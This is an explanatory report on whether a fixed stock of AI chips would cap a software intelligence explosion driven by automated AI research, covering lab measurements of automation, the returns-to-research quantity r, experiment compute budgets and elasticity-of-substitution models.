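# Whether a fixed supply of computing power would stop automated AI research from accelerating

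## Automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips

Developers can improve AI systems by training them with more computing power, or compute, or by finding better software. Software here means everything apart from the hardware: the model's design, its training procedure and data, and the prompts and tools around it. Compute comes from accelerators, chips such as GPUs that are built to train and run AI models. Adding to the stock of accelerators takes years because it requires building factories and data centres. AI systems already do much of the work of the researchers who develop better software, and the leading companies want to automate the rest.

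If AI systems can do AI research, the number of researchers can grow quickly, because another copy of a program needs only the compute to run it, but the number of chips cannot grow as fast. Researchers rarely know that an idea works until they have trained a model with it, which requires those same chips. A fixed supply of chips may therefore cap the pace of progress no matter how many automated researchers generate ideas. The main reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, as they have in the past, so the same chips can support more and more research.

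### From an idea to a better model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, would learn more from the same text if the easier passages came first. So far this has required only thought. To test the idea, the researcher trains two small models that differ only in the order of the text. Researchers usually compare such models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They can also use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of its training, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). If the new order gives a lower loss, a cautious team repeats the comparison with larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

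Researchers combine the surviving ideas in the main training run, which has two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. This can occupy a large data centre for months. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Here the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The company releases the finished model to customers, and its own researchers use it to work on the next one.

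A company uses the same kinds of chip for three purposes. *Experiment compute* is the computing power it uses to test research ideas, as with the two small models above. *Training compute* is what it uses for a model's main training run. *Inference compute* is what it uses to run trained models, whether they answer customers' questions or help with research.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, as reported by the news site Aigazine. Most of it, about $4.5 billion, went to basic research, experimental runs and unreleased models. The final training of GPT-4.5 and other models took only about $480 million, and inference took $2 billion, excluding what Microsoft ran on its own machines.

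Those figures date from before AI did much of the research. An automated researcher is a running copy of an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher, and running it uses inference compute. So a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between automated researchers and experiments.

### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

AI companies have begun to publish their own measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides model development into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). Automation has gone further in engineering. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging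 eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code rather than their value. Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median answer was that the newest model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

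Results on research tasks are more uneven. Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the exercise gives the model its goal. To test judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

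In September Anthropic followed with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tries to put all of the company's research and development on one scale. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. The percentages are based on some 15,000 tasks that Anthropic drew from internal records for July. Claude graded the tasks, so the index depends on the model's own judgment of how much it does.

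OpenAI gives a broadly similar account. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it reports that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. This work already uses a noticeable amount of inference compute. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves.

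It is harder to say how much faster AI itself is improving as a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this at Anthropic in October and concluded that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That estimate deserves some caution, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it allowed more than one plausible interpretation.

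Still, the twofold gain in pace is much smaller than the eightfold gain in code. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that something other than writing code limits the pace. One candidate is human review, which Anthropic reports has already become a bottleneck. Another is compute. In the same report, Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, and that progress depends largely on how many experiments researchers can run at once. The models are also not ready to replace whole employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

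### What a software intelligence explosion is

The idea that machines might design better machines, which would design still better ones, is an old one. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the phrase "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good in 1965. Sceptics have often replied that however clever the machines became, they would have to wait for someone to make new chips.

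That answer doesn't cover the possibility that AI systems might become far more capable on existing chips, through software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examined this case and named it a "software intelligence explosion". That same year, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Cunningham also quotes, described the same process as a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve their own algorithms "on a fixed stock of compute".

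A software intelligence explosion, then, is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software, with no added chips. The words "keeps accelerating" matter. If automation made research ten times faster once and for all, that would be a dramatic event, but it would not be an explosion in this sense. Some writers draw the line elsewhere. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean by an intelligence explosion a dramatic AI-driven speedup that packs years of advances into months or less. (Their 22 authors include Eth and Davidson, so the two works are not independent of each other.)

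Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed to isolate the software loop and test whether it can sustain itself, though they acknowledge that chip production would continue after AI research is automated. If the loop can sustain itself, added chips would only make an explosion more likely. Software is also worth studying separately because improvements to it can be used sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware requires manufacturing and construction. The question also matters for policy, because many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or on rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute. These would be much less effective if AI could improve dramatically without more chips or training compute.

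Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, so a company that has just finished a training run can use the same chips to run many copies as automated researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that probably hundreds of thousands of copies could be run for the largest models of early 2025, rising to many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues base their estimate on tokens (word fragments). OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI systems working on research tasks produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues widen to a range of 2 million to 200 million.

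Both estimates assume that an AI as good as an expert needs about as much computing power to run as present systems do, which may be wrong. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first such systems could need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of a human expert's, so 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the computing power needed to fall soon afterwards.

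### Papers, doublings and the quantity r

Eth and Davidson use a deliberately crude model to explain how such a workforce could either make progress that speeds up further progress or use up the easy ideas and slow down. In the model, all progress consists of writing papers. Each automated researcher writes one a month and never gets better or faster at it. The papers reduce the computing power each researcher needs, so every doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers.

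If one automated researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, that doubling takes two months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If ideas then get harder to find so quickly that each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling needs 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. The number of researchers doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, a pattern Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

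The outcome reverses if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then needs 3 papers, which two researchers finish in 1.5 months, and the third takes a little over a month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before it. The boundary between speeding up and slowing down is where the number of papers needed doubles each time. It then grows at the same rate as the workforce, so every doubling takes two months.

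| Doubling of efficiency | Researchers at work | Papers needed, and months taken, if the papers triple each time | If they double | If they grow 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
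| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

Taken literally, the model implies infinitely many doublings within eight months, because the times in the right-hand column (2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on) add up to 8. That is impossible, since real software must run into physical limits at some point. Nobody knows how far those limits lie above the first automated researchers.

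The columns differ in their *returns to research effort*, written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort in this model is the total number of papers so far. If each doubling of efficiency needs k times as many papers as the last, then after the first few doublings the total also grows about k-fold each time, so r = 1/log₂k. This makes r about 0.63 when k is 3, exactly 1 when k is 2, and about 1.7 when k is 1.5. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

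A fizzle can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings together make the software about 30 times better in a bit under a year. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Economists write the same idea as an equation for the growth of software quality A. Chan and colleagues use the version dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how well extra researchers add up (it is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work), and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, because better software means more researchers or better ones. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time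 if λ is larger than β, which is again the condition that r exceeds 1, since r = λ/β. The model with the papers is the special case in which λ equals 1. Published estimates allow the real r to be either above or below 1.

### The two obstacles, and the proposed way round them

In the model with the papers, chips only run the researchers, and writing a paper takes a month of thought and no experiments. The equation has the same gap, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave compute and data out of it for simplicity. Once experiments and training runs are included, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, and Eth and Davidson name two things that could prevent one.

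A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at a time, and adding researchers does not change that. People have also measured the progress of AI software in years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the added chips. Each new scale of hardware may also have opened up easy improvements that nobody could have found at smaller scales, and a fixed stock offers no new scales. To account for this, Eth and Davidson lower their guess for r to a range that includes 1.

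Training time is the other obstacle. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes, say, three months to train, then ten generations take two and a half years, however capable the researchers are.

Eth and Davidson propose that better algorithms could ease both problems by reducing the computation that experiments and training runs need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 large language model) on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size, and the number of experiments would rise without new chips. Training runs could also get shorter. Suppose a run takes two months and training then becomes 30 times more efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Further efficiency gains could shorten later runs in the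 same way. Eth and Davidson conclude that the need to retrain would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they describe both obstacles as open questions. Chan and colleagues, writing eighteen months later, still call the evidence on compute mixed and find no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would limit progress.

How much efficiency gains speed up research depends largely on whether useful experiments can stay the same size. If researchers can learn what they need from models as small as GPT-3, being able to train GPT-3 on a laptop would greatly help them. But a company that becomes 30 times more efficient will also want to train more powerful models, and it may have to test its ideas on more powerful models too. If experiments have to keep up with the largest models, each efficiency gain goes into making the experiments bigger, and the number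 that fits on the chips may not rise at all.

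## How many experiments a fixed stock of chips can run

The number of experiments a company can run at once is the number of chips it has set aside for experiments divided by the number each experiment needs. How many it can finish in a year also depends on how long each experiment lasts. This is easiest to calculate in chip-days (one chip working for one day). A company with 50,000 chips for experiments has about 18 million chip-days a year.

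If each experiment takes 1,000 chips for three days, the company can run 50 at once and about 6,000 a year. That gives each of 500 human researchers one experiment a month, which may well be enough. If a million automated researchers share the same 6,000 experiments, each gets one about every 160 years.

The company can run many more experiments if they are small. If each takes 8 chips for one day, it can run 6,250 at once and about 2.3 million a year, or about two a year for each of the million researchers. That is far more than one every 160 years, but still very few for a researcher that works around the clock. More efficient algorithms would let the researchers do more with the same chip-days.

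Most of the million researchers would not have to be idle, because many can work on the same experiment. If the company ran 6,000 large experiments a year, each could receive about 160 researcher-years of thought before it ran. Some of that thought would surely improve the experiments, but the company still could not run more than 6,000 of that size a year.

The leading companies have far more than 50,000 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of computing power. If OpenAI had given 800,000 of those to experiments, which is probably an overestimate, it could have run almost 100,000 of the large experiments a year. With a million researchers, each could still have run only one about every ten years.

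All these figures assume that every chip is always busy, which is too optimistic. Experiments waste more chip time than final training runs do, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and researchers have to debug them. AI systems may already be recovering some of that time. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and that attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting. But recovering wasted time can only bring the number of experiments up to what the fixed budget allows.

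### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

The million automated researchers also need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues put one company's workforce at 2 million to 200 million, using a method that Epoch AI had used in October 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. Epoch AI's original calculation shows where the uncertainty comes from.

Epoch AI started from press reports suggesting that OpenAI was then using about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run its models, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending each day, and got 20 trillion tokens. Its final median estimate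 was 19 trillion.

The number of tokens in a day's work is much harder to estimate. People think at perhaps 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and on that basis OpenAI could have run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could have run 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

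Chan and colleagues count half a million tokens as a day's research, which is between Epoch AI's two measures of a working day. Their estimate includes all of the company's inference compute, including what now serves customers, and sets aside no chips for the experiments the automated researchers would want to run.

That last omission greatly affects the budget. If 480,000 chips can do the work of 20 million researchers, the middle of Chan and colleagues' range, each chip can do the work of about 40. The work of a million researchers would occupy about 24,000 chips, though the number could be as low as 2,400 or as high as 240,000.

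Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses half to run 2 million automated researchers and half to run experiments. Each researcher then gets about 9 chip-days of experiments a year, enough for a one-day test on 8 chips. Buying more chips doesn't raise that share if the company keeps dividing them evenly, because the number of researchers grows in proportion. If it instead uses 10,000 chips to run 400,000 researchers and the other 90,000 for experiments, each researcher can run about ten of these tests a year.

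A company short of compute for experiments would probably run far fewer AI researchers than its chips allowed, or let each of them think for longer. Chan and colleagues' figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the workforce than as a forecast. The best division of compute between researchers and experiments depends on how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Prices suggest that the thinking done by AI agents is already a considerable expense next to small tests. OpenAI reports that its median researcher was using $600 or more a day on AI agents, and that the figure at the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Renting an H100 costs between $1.50 and $3 an hour on the assumptions that Denain and Wu use, so an 8-chip test lasting a day costs roughly $300 to $600, and a three-day experiment on 1,000 chips costs $100,000 to $200,000. OpenAI values its researchers' usage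 at the prices that outside customers pay, which probably exaggerates how many chips the agents occupy. But the usage has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### How companies divide their compute

Companies rarely disclose how they use their chips. The best-known estimate, by Epoch AI, is that the final training of released models accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The R&D total of $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, so part of it is a projection. Epoch AI made its own estimate of the cost of the final training runs. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. It then added the cost of GPT-4o, the video model Sora and several smaller models.

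Another reported ratio points the opposite way. The news site The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training. Whitfill and Wu (2025) use this 1:3 ratio in an econometric estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and acknowledge that the variable they derive from it is their coarsest. The 9:1 and 1:3 ratios differ by a factor of 27, even though both come from the same reporting.

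Most of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "training". The reported figures were $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI notes that the two labels are unclear. The $3 billion may well include trial runs and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI counts only the runs that produced a released model as final training, and counts everything else as research. It also assumes that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years, and so doubles the $1 billion.

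Epoch AI's division is the more useful of the two for estimating the experiment budget, since a trial run occupies the same chips however the accounts classify it. It overstates the budget somewhat, because the nine-tenths not used for final runs includes computing used to generate artificial training data and to train models that were never released, and not all of that tested new ideas.

Newer figures suggest that OpenAI in 2024 was not unusual. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Wu then found that final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's falls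 to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain.

The table also includes Epoch AI's data on spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and its estimate that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the last column covers the full year up to the end of the period shown.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute |
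|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half of the total | about half of the total | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

The Anthropic figures come from the company's December 2025 projections, as The Information reported them, and are less certain than the Chinese companies' published accounts.

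The two rows for OpenAI show that a company's experiments need not grow as fast as its stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, an increase of about 2.4-fold. R&D's share of compute spending fell from almost three-quarters to only about half, so R&D spending rose only from $5 billion to roughly $8 billion, and most of the added spending went to serving customers.

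Once a company had automated researchers, it might prefer to use its inference compute on them and let its customers wait. But a company that divides its chips evenly between R&D and inference could double its R&D compute only once this way, and it would lose the revenue that pays for the next chips. At present, training and customer use compete for smaller amounts of compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand to save money.

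None of these accounts separates experiments from automated researchers, the division that matters most here. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report the amounts that go to human staff, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. They argue that without these figures, nobody outside the companies can estimate well how much research effort contributes to progress.

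### Whether researchers already run short of compute

AI researchers often mention compute as a limit, though they disagree about how serious it is. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sixteen of the interviews touched on possible limits to progress towards automated research. Compute came up in 11 of them and data in 5.

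Those 11 researchers disagreed about whether compute would stop an intelligence explosion. Some saw limited compute as an engineering problem that more construction would solve, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth. The number is also a poor estimate of how common these views are, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose them partly through personal recommendations, and had one author alone sort the answers into themes. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

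Fifteen of the participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be the harder part for AI. But two of them thought AI systems could easily produce any number of ideas, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad. If they are right, automating idea generation would make experiments scarcer, because testing an idea usually means running an experiment. A researcher at one of the leading companies said that human time is now a severe constraint, and expected that constraint to disappear once models can judge their own answers.

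Participants in 10 of Field and colleagues' interviews said that a company with limited compute has to choose between serving customers and speeding up its own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case the company would gain more by using it for research than by selling it to customers. But participants in an equal number of interviews argued the opposite, that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors and cannot afford to withhold a good model from customers.

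OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. The number of experiments per researcher who ran at least one was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The agents may have contributed to this increase, but so may the large growth in OpenAI's stock of compute over the same period, and the company has not tried to separate the two causes. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

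Better evidence of scarcity comes from OpenAI, which restricted work on its Astra models on August 7 because early tests suggested that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. The chips allotted to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, and staff described finding new uses for the chips they could no longer use on Astra. So OpenAI seems to have had worthwhile runs waiting for chips. It is harder to tell how useful those runs were, since a company would presumably run its best experiments first.

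### How fixed the stock is

In reality the supply of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

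A single company can grow faster than the world supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, but still used only 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's spending on compute is now rising faster than OpenAI's. Its October 2026 share prospectus shows that it has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

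Leading AI companies cannot keep expanding their computing stock faster than the rest of the world for long. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. For their stock to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy.

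How much this growth matters depends on how quickly the software improves. In Eth and Davidson's fast case, the second doubling of efficiency takes 19 days. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year gets about 5% larger in that time, so the supply is effectively fixed for a process that fast. Over two years, the stock grows to six times its original size. The company with 50,000 chips for experiments would then have more than 300,000 and could run about 38,000 of the large experiments a year. A million researchers would still each get only one every 26 years.

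New chips may also add automated researchers faster than they add experiments. According to an estimate Epoch AI published in November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Pretraining experiments depend mainly on raw computing capacity, so they would gain less from new chips than the automated researchers would. Reinforcement learning experiments would gain more than pretraining experiments, because they consist largely of running the model on one task after another.

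## How far research labour can replace compute

Automated researchers can replace some compute by thinking more about each experiment, since finding a mistake before an experiment runs avoids wasting compute on it. People generally accept that this works to some extent, but they disagree about how much faster AI would improve if the number of researchers grew by a factor of a thousand or a million while the chips stayed the same.

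People who expect compute to limit progress argue from four premises:

1. Improving AI software takes both research labour and experiment compute.
2. Neither can fully replace the other.
3. The stock of chips is fixed, and experiment compute with it.
4. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

The first three premises imply a limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. They help at first, but once they have got all they can out of each experiment, another million of them add almost nothing. The fourth premise implies that progress then slows down, because the company does a fixed amount of research each month and each improvement takes more research than the last. Tom Davidson calls this argument the best objection to a software intelligence explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought,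 2025), but gives a long list of reasons for not accepting it.

Premise 3 is assumed here, and premises 1 and 4 are not controversial. AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helps only once. Premise 2 is too vague, because it is compatible with a ceiling of either twice or a thousand times today's pace.

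### The ceiling on the pace of research

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 0.7% more machinery per worker, σ is 0.7. If firms could not change the mix, σ would be 0. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one makes the other less useful.

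The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function turns this number into a prediction about output. For AI research, it gives the amount of research F that a company gets from experiment compute K and research labour L:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, describes how much compute contributes. The exponent ρ is another way of expressing σ, and is 0 when σ is 1 and negative when σ is below 1. If K and L are measured in multiples of their present amounts, then K, L and F all equal 1 today.

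If ρ is −0.4 and compute stays at 1, the labour term L^(−0.4), or 1/L^0.4, shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term is left in the limit, so F approaches γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights (γ = 0.5), this is 2^2.5, or about 6, so even an unlimited number of researchers could do research only about six times as fast as today's staff. The ceiling rises to 2^5, or 32, when ρ is −0.2, and to 2^10, or 1,024, when ρ is −0.1. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and there is no ceiling. With equal weights, a hundred times the labour always gives ten times the research.

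The table shows how many times faster research goes as labour grows, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

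The rows barely differ at first, so a company in the early stages of automation could hardly tell from its own progress which row applied to it. At Anthropic, for instance, code output had risen eightfold and the pace of progress about twofold. If code output were a good measure of labour, eight times the labour on fixed compute would give 2.3 times the research at σ = 0.7 and 2.8 times at σ = 1. Neither the measurement of code output nor that of progress is nearly precise enough to show which value of σ is right.

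The ceiling also depends on the weights, which Davidson sets equal for simplicity. At ρ = −0.4, a compute weight of two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 6 to just under 3, while a weight of one-third raises it to about 16.

### When progress would keep accelerating

The CES function gives the amount of research at one moment. To see how progress develops over time, Whitfill and Wu put it into a growth law:

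dA/dt = θA^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, θ is a constant, λ is the same as in Chan and colleagues' equation, and φ is their 1 − β. Ideas get harder to find when φ is below 1. After full automation, L again grows in proportion to A, while K stays fixed. Whether A grows explosively then depends on σ.

If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for compute indefinitely, and the condition for acceleration is φ + λ > 1. This is the same as r > 1, the condition in the model where research consists only of writing papers.

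If σ is exactly 1, the condition for an explosion is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. Adding labour can then raise research output without limit, but labour's effect is scaled by its weight, 1 − γ. If labour and compute have equal weights, r must be above 2. The central estimates of r that Tadepalli collects, for fields including computer chess and language models, run from 0.83 to 1.89, so an explosion might not happen even without a ceiling on what labour can contribute.

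If σ is below 1, research effort cannot rise above its ceiling, so growth can explode only if φ > 1, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier to find. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion eventually, without any automation. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

These conditions describe the very long run. If σ is a little below 1, progress can still accelerate for a while before the ceiling starts to matter, and how long depends on how much an extra researcher still adds. Let ε be the percentage by which F rises when labour rises by 1%. Under the growth law, progress speeds up as long as r × ε is above 1. With equal weights, ε starts at 0.5. It stays there if σ is 1 and shrinks as labour grows if σ is lower.

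### The estimate from manufacturing

Davidson was mainly answering Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that compute would be a bottleneck. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at estimates from other parts of the economy. Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014) had estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett argue that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

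Davidson could not tell where the figure of less than tenfold came from, and reconstructed the argument as a ceiling of about 6 on the pace of progress. (He rounds ρ to −0.4. A σ of exactly 0.7 gives a ceiling of 5.) Total improvement can keep growing under such a ceiling, so this reconstruction does not fully support Erdil and Barnett's conclusion. The growth law does support it. At σ = 0.7, ε falls from 0.5 to 0.27 by the time labour has grown tenfold, so acceleration stops before that point unless r is above 3.7, and almost all published estimates of r are lower. Erdil and Barnett's claim therefore follows from their assumptions, but their use of a value of σ from factories is doubtful.

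Erdil and Barnett offer two other pieces of evidence. Of the kinds of software they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest improvement in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that labour can't replace them. They also point out that researchers in every field have long automated their own work, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and lately AI coding tools, yet science has not accelerated dramatically. That is evidence that the tasks within research depend on one another, but they concede that it is weaker evidence about whether labour can replace experiments. They describe all this evidence as low in quality, and conclude only that an explosion is unlikely by default.

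The manufacturing estimate has come down. Oberfield and Raval build their estimate up from individual plants, combining how each plant substitutes machines for workers with how production moves between plants. Their final version (Oberfield and Raval 2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which corresponds to a ceiling between 2 and 5. A later draft of their paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, cites higher estimates by other economists: 0.78 and 0.80 for manufacturing, and 1.3 to 1.6 for whole economies.

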